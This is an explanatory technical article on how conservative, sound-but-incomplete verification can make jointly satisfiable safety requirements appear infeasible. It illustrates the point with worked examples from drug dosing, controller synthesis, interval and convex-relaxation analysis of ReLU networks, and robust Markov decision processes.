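# False conflicts between safety requirements caused by conservative verification

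## When is a conflict between safety requirements real, and when is it false?

A false conflict between safety requirements, also called "spurious infeasibility", is a verdict that no policy (a rule for choosing a system's actions) can meet all of the requirements together, when in reality some policy can. Such verdicts are a by-product of conservative verification, in which engineers approve a system only after proving that it stays safe in a simplified and deliberately pessimistic model of the world. The pessimism guards against approving something dangerous, but it also adds dangers that don't exist in the real world, and a policy that would do well in reality may fail against one of them. If every policy fails against some imaginary danger, the requirements look incompatible. Engineers meet this problem when generating programs and controllers automatically from specifications, planning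 under uncertainty, and verifying neural networks. It also affects proposals for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees.

### Policies, world models, specifications and verifiers

A policy is a rule, such as a thermostat's switching rule, that chooses the system's action from what the system has observed so far. A world model is a mathematical description of how the environment can respond to the system's actions. The joint specification is the set of all the safety requirements, every one of which must hold. A verifier is a procedure that proves that a policy meets the specification in the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In the paper's sense, a system is guaranteed safe when the verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies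 the specification relative to the world model.

Their formal definitions are useful well outside AI. A policy takes the whole sequence of past observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because in some cases, such as human behaviour, no single distribution is credible. The model then lists several, and the verifier must check the specification against each. The specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. Yes-or-no requirements use only the values 0 and 1, and they are enough for the argument below.

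A joint specification is feasible if at least one policy satisfies it. Researchers in synthesis, the automatic construction of programs and controllers from specifications, usually call such a specification "realizable". In *Sciduction*, Seshia (2012) describes synthesis as a game between the system and its environment. The specification is realizable if the system has a winning strategy, one that satisfies the specification for every sequence of inputs the environment can produce.

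### Soundness, completeness and the two kinds of approximation

A verifier is sound if everything it approves meets the specification in the world model. Even a verifier that rejects everything is sound. Completeness is supposed to rule that verifier out, but not every definition does. Seshia calls a verifier complete if it answers "no" whenever the system violates the property, which is also true of the verifier that rejects everything. His definition for synthesis is stronger, since it calls a technique complete if it outputs a satisfying system whenever one exists. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of neural networks, has a matching definition for verifiers, under which a complete verifier can certify every valid explanation. A false conflict is a failure of completeness in this stronger sense, and it can occur even when the verifier is sound.

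Complete verification often takes too much computation, and for some problems it is impossible. The usual substitute is an over-approximation, a description that contains every behaviour the real system can show and possibly others that it cannot. An under-approximation contains only behaviours the real system can show, but possibly not all of them. *Software Verification and Graph Similarity for Automated Evaluation of Students' Assignments* (2012) discusses program loops, which are a simple example. Bounded model checking under-approximates a loop by following it for a limited number of passes, so it misses bugs that appear only on later passes. Abstract interpretation over-approximates the loop by replacing exact values with coarser descriptions such as ranges. If the over-approximated program has no bug, neither does the original, but a bug in the over-approximated program may be a false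 alarm.

No tool can report every bug in every program without raising some false alarms, because no algorithm can decide for all programs whether they halt. Someone therefore has to choose between missing some bugs and raising some false alarms. For grading homework, the same paper argues for missing some real bugs, because false reports would confuse students. Safety engineers mostly choose to tolerate false alarms instead, and false conflicts between requirements are one result.

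A failed proof from a sound but incomplete verifier is also easy to misread. In abstract interpretation of a neural network, the computed bounds enclose all the values the network can produce, so if the bounds satisfy the property, the network does too. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier returns what *FAME* calls a "don't know", meaning that the property may hold but the verifier cannot prove it. Similarly, in program verification, a search may fail to find an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the program preserves. Seshia notes that the property may then stay unproved, but that no buggy system passes as correct. False conflicts often arise when people treat a "don't know" for every candidate policy as proof that none of them satisfies the requirements.

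### Why success proves more than failure

The asymmetry follows from a short argument about sets. Let S be a set of world models, and let C(S) be the set of policies that meet every requirement in every model of S. Adding a model to S gives each policy one more test to pass and takes no test away, so C(S) can only shrink or stay the same. Therefore, if S lies inside a larger set T, then C(T) lies inside C(S). *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) uses the same relation. Robust optimization looks for decisions that remain feasible for every value of the uncertain data in a given set, and enlarging that set adds constraints.

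Now suppose that S contains the true system, m*. The truly safe policies are C({m*}), the ones that meet every requirement in the one model that is correct. Since {m*} lies inside S,

C(S) ⊆ C({m*}).

If C(S) has a member, that member is truly safe, so the joint specification is feasible. If C(S) is empty, we can't infer from the formula whether any truly safe policy exists, because the empty set is contained in every set. An empty C(S) may reasonably make an engineer suspicious of the requirements, but it does not prove them incompatible.

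The argument assumes that S contains the true system. If it does not, even a non-empty C(S) does not prove that the requirements are compatible in that system. Engineers therefore cannot resolve a false conflict just by removing models from S until some policy passes. They need a reason to think that none of the removed models is the true one.

In symbolic control, engineers replace a physical system with a finite abstraction, a simplified model that treats many concrete states as one, and search the abstraction for a controller. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues, 2026) states that if the abstraction is sound, a controller that works there can be turned into a controller for the original system, but that if the search finds none, the original may still have one, because the abstraction contains trajectories that the original lacks.

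An under-approximation can show that a conflict is real. It contains only behaviours that the real system can produce, so if every policy fails in it, every policy also fails in the real system. Saoud and colleagues pair their sound abstraction with a second one that allows this inference. If no controller exists for the second abstraction, none exists for the original system. Dividing the state space more finely narrows the gap between the two abstractions. Their construction covers monotone systems, in which larger states, inputs and disturbances always lead to larger next states. They write that complete abstractions are intractable for systems in general.

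### A dose that nobody can guarantee

A made-up example from drug dosing can be worked by hand. When a patient takes a drug regularly, its level in the blood settles at the dose divided by the clearance, which measures how fast the body removes the drug. Suppose the level must be at least 10 for the drug to work and at most 20 to avoid toxicity. (The numbers are invented and the units omitted.) The policies considered are fixed doses, which the doctor chooses once.

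Uncertainty about drug clearance is realistic. *Pharmacokinetics in children with chronic kidney disease* (Schijvens, de Wildt and Schreuder, 2019) describes how the disease lowers the kidneys' clearance of drugs and changes the way the body absorbs, distributes and metabolizes them. It concludes that for many common drugs there is too little evidence to guide dosing.

Suppose the doctor knows only that the clearance lies between 1 and 2.5. The dose must be at least 25 to be effective at a clearance of 2.5, and at most 20 to stay below the toxic level at a clearance of 1. The doctor can satisfy either requirement alone across the whole range, with a dose of 30 for effectiveness or 15 for toxicity, but no dose satisfies both across the whole range, so C(S) is empty. Yet this patient's clearance is actually 1.4, so every dose from 14 to 28 meets both requirements. A dose of 20, for example,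 would give a level of about 14.3, well within the limits.

The calculation can safely use clearances of both 1 and 2.5 here, even though no patient has both at the same time. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that, in robust optimization, giving each constraint its own worst case leads to an equivalent problem. For example, a dose of 22 produces a toxic level of 22 if the clearance is 1, and a level of 8.8, which is too low to work, if the clearance is 2.5. Either possibility is enough to disqualify the dose. The problem is hard because the doctor must choose a dose before knowing the patient's clearance, and although each clearance in the range has a safe dose, no single dose is safe for all of them.

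The general condition takes two lines. Let the clearance lie between c_min and c_max. The dose d must satisfy

d ≥ 10 · c_max and d ≤ 20 · c_min.

Such a dose exists exactly when 10 · c_max ≤ 20 · c_min, that is, when the largest possible clearance is at most twice the smallest. The factor of two is the toxic limit divided by the effective limit, so a drug with limits of 10 and 30 would allow a threefold range of clearance. The requirements in the example conflict only because the largest possible clearance is 2.5 times the smallest.

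Twofold uncertainty is realistic. *Population pharmacokinetics, target attainment and individualized dosing of isavuconazole* reports on an antifungal drug in critically ill adults whose blood a machine oxygenates outside the body. Three groups of patients on the same maintenance dose had median apparent clearances of 2.83, 9.31 and 4.97 litres per hour. Those medians came from only three, two and two patients, and the differences were not statistically significant. Model-based estimates for all 15 patients gave group medians between 2.48 and 5.42 litres per hour. These figures are weak evidence about differences between the groups, but they give a sense of how much clearance can vary. Whether that much variation rules out a single dose for all patients depends on the drug's own limits.

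The threshold in the dose example is an instance of the radius of robust feasibility, the largest size that an uncertainty set can have while some decision still satisfies every constraint. Here, the uncertainty set is the set of world models that the evidence has not ruled out. Goberna, Jeyakumar and Li (2020) study this radius in *Calculating Radius of Robust Feasibility of Uncertain Linear Conic Programs*. They assume that the problem with exact data has a solution, so any infeasibility beyond the radius comes from the uncertainty alone. In one of their examples, two constraints on a single number x allow everything from −3 to 0 when the data are exact. If the data of each constraint may be off by up to a distance r, the allowed range shrinks as r grows. At r = √2, about 1.41, only x = −1 is left, and for any larger r no value of x is allowed.

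The dose example has a radius too. If the clearance can deviate by at most r from 1.75, the midpoint of the doctor's interval, the condition becomes 1.75 + r ≤ 2 · (1.75 − r), which gives r ≤ 7/12, or about 0.58. At the largest such r, only one dose is guaranteed, about 23.3. The doctor's interval has a half-width of 0.75, which exceeds this limit by less than a third, but that is enough to leave no guaranteed dose.

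### Three causes of the same verdict

An "infeasible" verdict can come from a real conflict, from ignorance or from approximation. Any of these can produce the bounds of 25 and 20, so the bounds alone are not enough to identify the cause.

A conflict is real when no policy of the permitted kind meets the joint specification in the real system. For example, suppose a hospital must give one fixed dose to all its patients, whose clearances range from 1 to 2.5. The range reflects actual differences between patients, not uncertainty about them, and no single dose suits everyone the hospital may have to treat. Better proofs will not resolve this conflict, and neither will further study of the patients as long as everyone must receive the same dose.

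*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) distinguishes two ways a specification can fail. It may be unsatisfiable because its requirements contradict each other, for example if the drug level had to be both above 20 and below 10. Or it may be satisfiable but unrealizable, meaning that some courses of events fulfil it, but no policy can guarantee one whatever the environment does. The paper's example is an arbiter, a component that gives two processes access to a shared resource. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, but must grant nothing while an external signal forbids access. It can easily follow both rules as long as the signal permits access. But the environment controls the signal, and if it forbids access for ever after a process makes a request, the arbiter has to break one of the rules.

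A plan for the environment that defeats every policy, like this one, is called a counterstrategy. It proves that the requirements are infeasible and helps locate the conflict. Kress-Gazit and Torfah show that the access rule and the duty to answer just one of the processes are already infeasible together. They call such an infeasible subset of the requirements an unrealizable core. The arbiter's specification has two minimal cores, one for each process.

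A proof of infeasibility applies to the world model, so the conflict is real only if the actual system can behave as the counterstrategy does. Kress-Gazit and Torfah acknowledge that a signal that forbids access forever is not necessarily realistic. If the signal in the actual device permits access again and again, an arbiter that waits for it can satisfy every requirement, and the conflict was false even though the proof was correct.

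In the case of the single patient, the conflict is ignorance-induced, so only new information, or a policy that gathers it, can remove it. The patient has one clearance, but nobody has measured it, so the interval from 1 to 2.5 now describes the doctor's uncertainty rather than real variation. C(S) really is empty, because the arithmetic is exact and a faster computer or a cleverer proof would return the same bounds. The doctor can correctly conclude that no fixed dose is guaranteed to be safe, but not that no safe dose exists, because the doses from 14 to 28 are safe. A test that showed the clearance to be no higher than 2 would leave a guaranteed dose of 20, and a test that placed it between 1.2 and 1.6 would leave every dose from 16 to 24.

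The correct statement is also limited to fixed doses. A doctor who measures the drug level and adjusts the dose follows a policy that the calculation did not cover. Seshia uses the term "structure hypothesis" for a restriction on the form of what a synthesis procedure looks for, and he calls the hypothesis valid if, whenever a solution exists, one exists in the restricted form. Unless someone has shown that the restriction to fixed doses is valid in this sense, failing to find a fixed dose that works does not rule out success with another kind of policy.

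Approximation can produce the verdict even when the evidence is good enough. Suppose that a laboratory has placed the patient's clearance between 1.3 and 1.5. Every dose from 15 to 26 is now safe across the whole interval, so C(S) has plenty of members. But suppose also that the verifier works on an abstraction with a single category, "reduced clearance", for everything from 1 to 2.5. It will compute the same bounds of 25 and 20 as before and approve nothing. Write A(S) for the list of policies that the verifier approves. For a sound verifier,

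A(S) ⊆ C(S) ⊆ C({m*}),

and safe policies can drop out at either inclusion. Ignorance removes them between the truly safe policies and C(S). Approximation removes them between C(S) and the approved list. A conflict of this kind is approximation-induced, and more computation or a better proof method can remove it. Here it would be enough to split the category, without another look at the patient.

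Controller synthesis regularly runs into false conflicts. *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis* (2017) presents an algorithm that divides a large system into subsystems and looks for a controller for each. If the algorithm finishes for all of them, the controllers together make the original system satisfy the specification. But the algorithm may fail to find a satisfying controller even when one exists, because it works with over-approximations of the states that the system can reach. Unstable dynamics and strong disturbances between subsystems make these over-approximations very large. The algorithm is then unlikely to finish in reasonable time, so the engineer may never get a verdict.

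Ignorance and approximation can also occur together. If the laboratory had narrowed the clearance only to between 1 and 2.2, splitting the verifier's category would reduce the lower bound on the dose from 25 to 22, which is still above 20. Further splitting would not reduce it any more. The rest of the gap comes from ignorance, and somebody would have to test the patient again to close it.

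## How can a sound simplification hide every safe policy?

In the dosing example, a verifier that grouped all reduced clearances together approved no dose, although many doses were safe. An abstraction can hide every safe policy for a controller that reacts to a changing state in much the same way, even if the controller's sensors and arithmetic are perfect. This happens when the abstraction requires the controller to choose an action before it knows the exact state.

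### One action for a whole cell

Engineers often solve the synthesis game between controller and environment on an abstraction, which groups concrete states into abstract states, or cells. The controller chooses one action for each cell, and the environment then picks the concrete state, so the action has to work from every state in the cell. Treating the environment as an opponent is a convenient way to cover every case, although real environments are rarely hostile.

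*Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* (Fu, Dimitrova and Topcu, 2014) builds this bias into the rules of an abstract game. The controller can make a move only if every concrete state in the cell allows it, while the environment can make any move that at least one of those states allows. A cell counts as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. The abstraction is therefore sound, but a counterexample in the abstract game may be spurious.

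For example, suppose a number x must stay between 0 and 2. At each step the controller reads x exactly and chooses u = 0, 1 or 2, and the next value of x is 2x − u. The choice u = 0 is safe when x is between 0 and 1, u = 1 is safe when x is between 0.5 and 1.5, and u = 2 is safe when x is between 1 and 2. Every permitted x therefore has a safe action, and one safe policy is to choose u = 0 when x is at most 1 and u = 2 otherwise.

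Now let the verifier treat the whole interval from 0 to 2 as one cell. The controller has to name a single u for all of it:

- u = 0 leads to somewhere between 0 and 4.
- u = 1 leads to somewhere between −1 and 3.
- u = 2 leads to somewhere between −2 and 2.

None of these ranges fits inside the permitted interval, so the verifier finds no controller. Yet it can find one for each half of the specification alone. Always choosing 0 keeps x at or above 0, because doubling a nonnegative number never makes it negative. Always choosing 2 keeps x at or below 2, because if x is at most 2, so is 2x − 2. The abstraction has created a conflict between "stay at or above 0" and "stay at or below 2" that doesn't exist in the real system.

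The environment's counterstrategy is to wait for the controller's choice and then place x accordingly, at 2 if the controller chose 0 and at 0 if it chose 2. (Against u = 1, either end works.) In reality x already has its value when the controller reads it. The difference is in the order of two phrases:

- In the real system, for every x there is a u such that 0 ≤ 2x − u ≤ 2.
- In the abstraction, there must be a u such that, for every x, 0 ≤ 2x − u ≤ 2.

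The doctor in the dosing example had to solve a problem of the second form because nobody had measured the patient's clearance. Here the controller knows x, but the proof omits this information. Using two cells instead of one would be enough to restore it.

Having the verifier accept any action that is safe from at least one state in the cell would not solve the problem. It would then accept u = 0, which is safe from x = 0.5 but unsafe from x = 2, where it sends the system to 4.

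The bias is also accurate for some real systems. If the sensor could report only that x was between 0 and 2, the controller really would have to choose u without knowing x, and no policy could guarantee both requirements. Fu and colleagues, who study robots with limited sensors, point out that an "unrealizable" verdict may come from the sensors or from the coarseness of the abstraction.

Simplifying a physical system can hide safe policies in further ways. The algorithm in *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis* over-approximates the states that the system can reach from a cell in one step, and it adds a transition to every cell that this larger set touches. If the set extends even slightly into a neighbouring cell, the simplified model lets the environment move the system anywhere in that cell. The engineer also has to choose a finite list of control inputs, and a longer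 list gives a better chance of finding a controller but takes more computation. In the doubling example, an engineer who listed only u = 1 would find no safe action at x = 0, however small the cells were. Both kinds of change are sound, because adding options for the environment or removing options from the controller can never cause an unsafe policy to be approved.

An abstraction can also ignore cooperation between the parts of a system. When the compositional algorithm designs a controller for one part, it treats the control inputs of the other parts as disturbances that may take any permitted value. In a building, the controller for one room would have to cope with any permitted heating in the other rooms, even though the same engineer designs all the controllers. To reduce this conservatism, the algorithm designs each controller on the assumption that the other parts meet their own share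 of the specification, which the finished controllers ensure.

Choosing a plan too early has a similar effect. In *Hierarchical decomposition of LTL synthesis problem for nonlinear control systems*, Meyer and Dimarogonas (2017) first choose a sequence of regions for a robot to visit, then find a path of neighbouring cells that connects them, and only then look for a controller that can follow the path. The path accounts for obstacles but not for how the robot moves. If no controller can follow it, a different path may still work, so they recommend trying another if refining the abstraction does not help within a reasonable number of rounds.

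### Intervals and quantities that depend on each other

Cells group states, and interval arithmetic similarly groups numbers. It replaces each number with a range and each operation on numbers with an operation on ranges. It is fast and sound, but it cannot record that two ranges belong to the same quantity. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts the largest possible x from the smallest and the smallest from the largest, and returns the range from −1 to 1.

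Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, give a rule for copying a value that shows how interval arithmetic loses information. If x ranges from 0 to 1, the pair (x, x) lies on the diagonal of a square. The interval rule returns the whole square, including corners such as (0, 1), where the two copies differ.

This loss can also create a false conflict. Suppose that one litre of water splits between two pipes in an unknown proportion, and that both pipes empty into a tank. The controller adds c litres, and the tank must end up with between 1.2 and 2.5 litres. The true total is 1 + c, so any c from 0.2 to 1.5 is safe. Interval arithmetic bounds each pipe's flow separately between 0 and 1 litre, so it bounds their sum between 0 and 2 litres. Under those bounds, the controller must add at least 1.2 litres to guarantee the minimum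 and at most 0.5 litres to guarantee the maximum. The verifier can find an amount that guarantees either requirement alone, but none that guarantees both. If the engineer simplifies the sum of the two flows to 1 before the analysis, the conflict disappears. The verdict therefore depends on how the model is written, even when two versions describe the same system.

### Boxes around a turning set

With several variables, interval arithmetic encloses the possible states in a box with sides parallel to the axes. The box fits badly if the true set has a different shape or orientation, and the misfit can build up over time. This is called the wrapping effect.

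Suppose a point rotates 45 degrees around a centre at each step, starting somewhere in a square that reaches 1 unit from the centre in each direction. The possible positions always form the same square, rotated, so none is ever more than √2, or about 1.41, units from the centre. But a verifier that can store only upright boxes has to draw a new box around the tilted square, and that box reaches 1.41 units in each direction. At the next step, the verifier rotates the whole larger box and draws another box around the result.

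The growth follows from the interval rule for linear steps, which Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) state in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. The rule computes each half-width of the new box by multiplying the old half-widths by the absolute values of the step's coefficients and adding the results. For a 45-degree turn, each coefficient has the absolute value 1/√2, so a half-width of r becomes r/√2 + r/√2 = √2 · r. The square itself stays the same size, but after ten steps the box is (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times as wide as the original square.

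Suppose the motion takes place in a corridor 10 units wide, and the controller chooses how far the centre is from each wall. The real motion needs about 1.41 units of room on either side. After five steps, the verifier's box reaches 5.66 units on either side, so it is more than 11 units wide and doesn't fit in the corridor. The controller can provably avoid either wall by moving the centre away from it, but no position lets it provably avoid both.

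As with the pipes, the loss comes from the calculation rather than the motion. The verifier could prevent this growth by merging two turns into one 90-degree turn before drawing a box, since a square turned by 90 degrees fits its old box exactly.

### Proofs of one fixed kind

A verifier can also miss a safe policy because it searches for only one kind of proof. A common way to prove safety is to find a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state. The number must be zero or less at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. The policy must also never take the system from a state where the number is zero or less to one where it is positive. If a function meets these conditions, the system can never reach an unsafe state. Engineers can't search through all functions, so they search within a family defined by a few coefficients, such as the quadratic functions.

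For example, a robot might start at −2 or 2 on a line with a ditch between −1 and 1 and fences at −3 and 3. It must stay out of the ditch and inside the fences, which it can do by standing still.

For the robot that stands still, the function 1 − x² proves that it avoids the ditch, and x² − 9 proves that it stays inside the fences. No single quadratic function proves both, because its graph would have to open both downwards and upwards. It would have to open downwards to be positive at 0 but not at −2 or 2, and upwards to be positive at −4 and 0 but not at −2. This argument uses only the starting positions and the unsafe positions, so it rules out a single quadratic proof for every policy. A verifier that required such a proof would therefore find the two requirements incompatible.

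The fourth-degree function (x² − 1)(x² − 9) is enough. It is −15 at both starting positions and positive in the ditch and beyond the fences. Restricting the search to quadratics is what Seshia calls a structure hypothesis, and it is invalid in this example.

The verifier could also accept the two quadratics as separate proofs about the same policy, but whether that works depends on the surroundings. Suppose the ground beyond the fences slopes, so a robot there would slide back into the ditch. Any quadratic that is positive at 0 but not at −2 or 2 treats positions far beyond the fences as acceptable, so it no longer proves that the robot avoids the ditch, even though a robot that stands still never goes near the fences.

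### Neural networks that interval analysis cannot certify

Researchers have proved when such losses are unavoidable for neural networks. A typical network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Tiny changes to an input can make a network misclassify it, so verifiers try to prove that a classifier is robust at a given point, meaning that it gives the same label to every input within some radius. Requiring robustness at several points gives a joint specification with one requirement per point, and the network takes the place of the policy. The requirements are in false conflict if a network that meets them all exists but the verifier cannot approve any network.

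Mirman and colleagues found such a case with three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 are labelled negative, and 0 is labelled positive. Neighbouring points are 2 units apart, so the designer can ask for robustness at every radius below 1. The function 1 − |x| achieves this, since it is positive between −1 and 1 and negative beyond them. A network with two ReLUs computes it exactly, as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Yet Mirman and colleagues prove that interval analysis cannot prove any ReLU network, of any size or shape, robust at all of these radii.

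In the two-ReLU network, each ReLU has an output between 0 and r when the input lies between −r and r. Interval analysis subtracts the largest value of each ReLU and gets a lower bound of 1 − 2r, so it can prove a positive label only for radii below 1/2. The true minimum is 1 − r, because one of the two ReLUs is always 0.

Other networks can do better, but none can reach every radius below 1. A continuous function with the required signs must equal 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs on a line, there is a smaller range strictly between those inputs for which interval analysis includes that output. At some radius below 1, the computed range for the middle point therefore contains 0, and the proof fails. A later version of the work, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader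 and Vechev, 2022), states the general result in terms of invertibility. If a continuous function of one number takes the same value at two inputs but at no input between them, as |x| does at −1 and 1, no ReLU network can represent it in a way that makes interval analysis precise everywhere. Flat stretches alone don't cause this problem. For example, the ReLU gives 0 for every negative input, and its interval bounds are exact. Baader and colleagues prove that ReLU networks can represent, with exact interval bounds, any continuous function of one number whose graph consists of straight pieces and never switches between rising and falling.

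The three-point limit rules out only a single network that interval analysis can prove robust at every radius below 1. For any one of those radii, a suitable network exists. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, by Vechev, Mirman and Baader, proves that for every continuous function there is a network that approximates it as closely as desired and whose interval bounds are as close as desired to the best possible ones. If the designer of the three-point classifier settles for a radius of 0.99, for example, the function 1 − |x| is never below 0.01 within that distance of 0, so a network whose bounds are off by less than 0.01 can be proved robust.

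Networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs face a stricter limit. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate between −1 and 1, and require the network's output to equal the label at each point. For a radius α of at most 1, interval analysis cannot prove that any such network is robust once there are at least 2/α + 5 points. When α is 0.5, for example, nine points are enough. A network with one hidden layer can still be robust at these points, but interval analysis cannot prove it. Deeper networks avoid this limit because their interval bounds can come close enough to the exact ones.

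### Tighter relaxations

If the limit comes from the proof method, a better method should be able to certify a network that interval analysis cannot. For the three points, it can. A convex relaxation replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a convex region that contains it. The triangle relaxation uses the smallest such region for each ReLU separately, and unlike an interval it keeps a link between the ReLU's input and its output. For an input x between −r and r, it gives

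ReLU(x) ≤ (r + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (r − x)/2.

When the verifier adds the two bounds, x cancels and the sum is at most r, so the lower bound for 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is 1 − r, which is exact. Around −2 and 2, one ReLU is always 0 and the other is linear, so the bounds there are exact too. The verifier can now prove the same two-ReLU network robust at every radius below 1, while interval analysis could certify it only up to a radius of 1/2.

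With two inputs, the triangle relaxation can also give bounds that are too loose. The maximum of x and y equals y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the maximum is at most 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3/2. Baader and colleagues prove that rewriting the network cannot fully fix this, because no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs.

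The theorem rules out a network that works on every box at once, but a designer with one known box may not need that. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, for example, the designer can pass the output h through one more step, 1 − ReLU(1 − h), which changes nothing because h never exceeds 1 on this box. Even plain interval analysis of the extended network then returns exactly the range from 0 to 1.

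Verifiers can also relax several ReLUs, or several of their inputs, together. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that a relaxation of this kind bounds the maximum exactly. It adds the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which holds because x and y are at most 1, and this rules out the false value of 3/2.

Their main result is negative, however. In one of their examples, the first part of a network has two outputs, which can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The rest of the network adds the distances of the two outputs from 1, and the true minimum of this sum is 1. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the sum is 0. A convex relaxation that treats the layers one at a time therefore cannot prove any lower bound above 0, so it could never verify a requirement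 that the output be at least 0.5, even though the network meets it.

Mao and colleagues call the general result a universal convex barrier. For any input region and any size of error, they construct a ReLU network on which the bounds are off by at least that much. Combining layers does not help unless the verifier treats the whole network as one block. If it combines only a fixed fraction of the layers, inserting enough layers that do nothing ensures that no combined group spans the two critical parts. They also formalised all their proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check each step.

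This barrier alone does not produce false conflicts of the three-point kind. In the three-point theorem, interval analysis fails for every network that could do the task, whereas the convex barrier shows only that each relaxation fails on some network. Someone who has to certify that network cannot avoid this failure, but a designer may be free to build a different network that computes the same function. Mao and colleagues prove that for any ReLU network and any single input region, there is an equivalent network whose bounds are exact even when the verifier treats the layers one at a time.

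To build it, they clip the output at its true minimum and maximum, much like the extra step for the maximum function above. This construction requires knowing the bounds in advance, so it can't be used to find them. Mao and colleagues contrast their theorem, which concerns one region, with the impossibility result of Baader and colleagues, which concerns every box, so the two are not directly comparable. A verifier can also get exact bounds for the original network by splitting the input region into pieces, though the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

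### Exact bounds in floating-point arithmetic

All these impossibility results assume exact real numbers, but computers use a finite set of floating-point numbers and round the result of each operation. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that the impossibility does not carry over to floating-point arithmetic. For any function of inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network exactly computes the function's values rounded to floating-point numbers, and interval analysis of that network returns the true minimum and maximum of the rounded function on every box. The theorem covers ReLU and most other activation functions used in practice.

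If a classifier of any kind is robust at a set of points, then some floating-point network gives those points the same labels, and interval analysis can prove that network robust at them. Interval analysis therefore need not create a false conflict between robustness requirements in floating-point arithmetic, as long as the designer is free to choose any network.

This does not contradict the earlier theorems, because a network over the real numbers would have to be exact on uncountably many boxes, while over floating-point numbers there are only finitely many. One step of the three-point proof also fails for floating-point numbers. That step relies on a continuous function equalling 0 somewhere between a positive and a negative value, but a floating-point function can be positive at one number and negative at the next.

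The theorem holds even for networks that contain only weighted sums and no nonlinear function. With exact arithmetic, such a network can compute only linear functions plus a constant, but floating-point rounding errors make it nonlinear. The result is an odd guide to practice, because engineers normally treat rounding errors as a nuisance and the theorem does not imply that ordinary training would find such a network.

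In practice, accuracy and provable robustness still look like conflicting requirements. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Hwang and colleagues report that ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy, while the best provably robust networks stay below 63%. In 2021, Mirman and colleagues offered their impossibility theorem as an explanation for a similar gap. The later theorems make that explanation less convincing, because they imply that if an accurate and robust classifier for these images exists, then a provably robust network exists too, and the difficulty is finding it.

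Part of that difficulty comes from training. Baader and colleagues describe how training networks to have good interval bounds restricts them so strongly that they lose accuracy. Tighter relaxations allow a wider choice of networks, but they make the training problem harder to solve, and training with plain intervals has consistently given better results. Mao and colleagues suggest training with relaxations that treat several neurons together, but leave practical algorithms to future work.

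## How can worst-case assumptions about the world hide every safe policy?

A verifier with exact proofs and fine-grained states can still reject every safe policy if its world model is too pessimistic. The set of world models that a policy must handle may be large because there is little evidence, which makes the conflict ignorance-induced, or because an engineer enlarged it to simplify the calculation, which makes the conflict approximation-induced.

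### One unknown treated as two

Suppose a robot draws screws from a large bin that mixes left-handed and right-handed ones. It needs a left-handed screw first and a right-handed one second. It must meet two requirements: it can draw only twice, and it must succeed at least 5% of the time. The share p of left-handed screws is unknown, but lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

The robot succeeds with probability p(1 − p). This is smallest at the ends of the range, where it equals 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so both requirements hold for every possible bin. But suppose the verifier picks the worst p separately for each draw. It then assumes that only 10% of the screws are left-handed for the first draw and that only 10% are right-handed for the second. This gives a success probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes the two requirements look incompatible, although no bin fits both assumptions.

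Giving each requirement its own worst case caused no problems in the dosing example. Here, a single requirement depends on both draws, so the verifier multiplies two worst cases that cannot occur together.

The usual framework for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). The system is in one of a finite list of states and chooses an action, then moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In a robust MDP, nobody knows these probabilities exactly. They lie somewhere in an uncertainty set 𝒫, and the aim is to find the policy π with the best worst case:

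max over π of (min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)),

where R(π, P) is the expected total reward under the probabilities P. If the robot earns a reward of 1 for a correct pair of screws, and delay costs nothing, R is its probability of success.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls an uncertainty set s-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state. An adversary can then choose the transition probabilities out of each state independently. Under a stricter version, (s, a)-rectangularity, the adversary can also choose separately for each action, as *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains. A quick check for non-rectangularity is to look for a parameter that affects the transitions out of two different states. The share p affects them both when the robot holds nothing and when it holds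 a left-handed screw, so the true uncertainty set is not rectangular, but the verifier used a rectangular one.

Engineers accept this loss because the exact calculation can be very hard. For general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it is unlikely to exist. The proof that Grand-Clément presents starts from a classic hard problem, deciding whether a round trip can visit every town exactly once, and turns it into a robust MDP. The states are towns, and each visit to the home town earns a reward. The adversary chooses the probabilities of moving along the available roads, and the probabilities into each town, like those out of it, must add up to 1. The adversary can push the reward down to a certain level exactly when such a round trip exists. The set is not rectangular because the condition on the probabilities into a town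 links the adversary's choices in different states.

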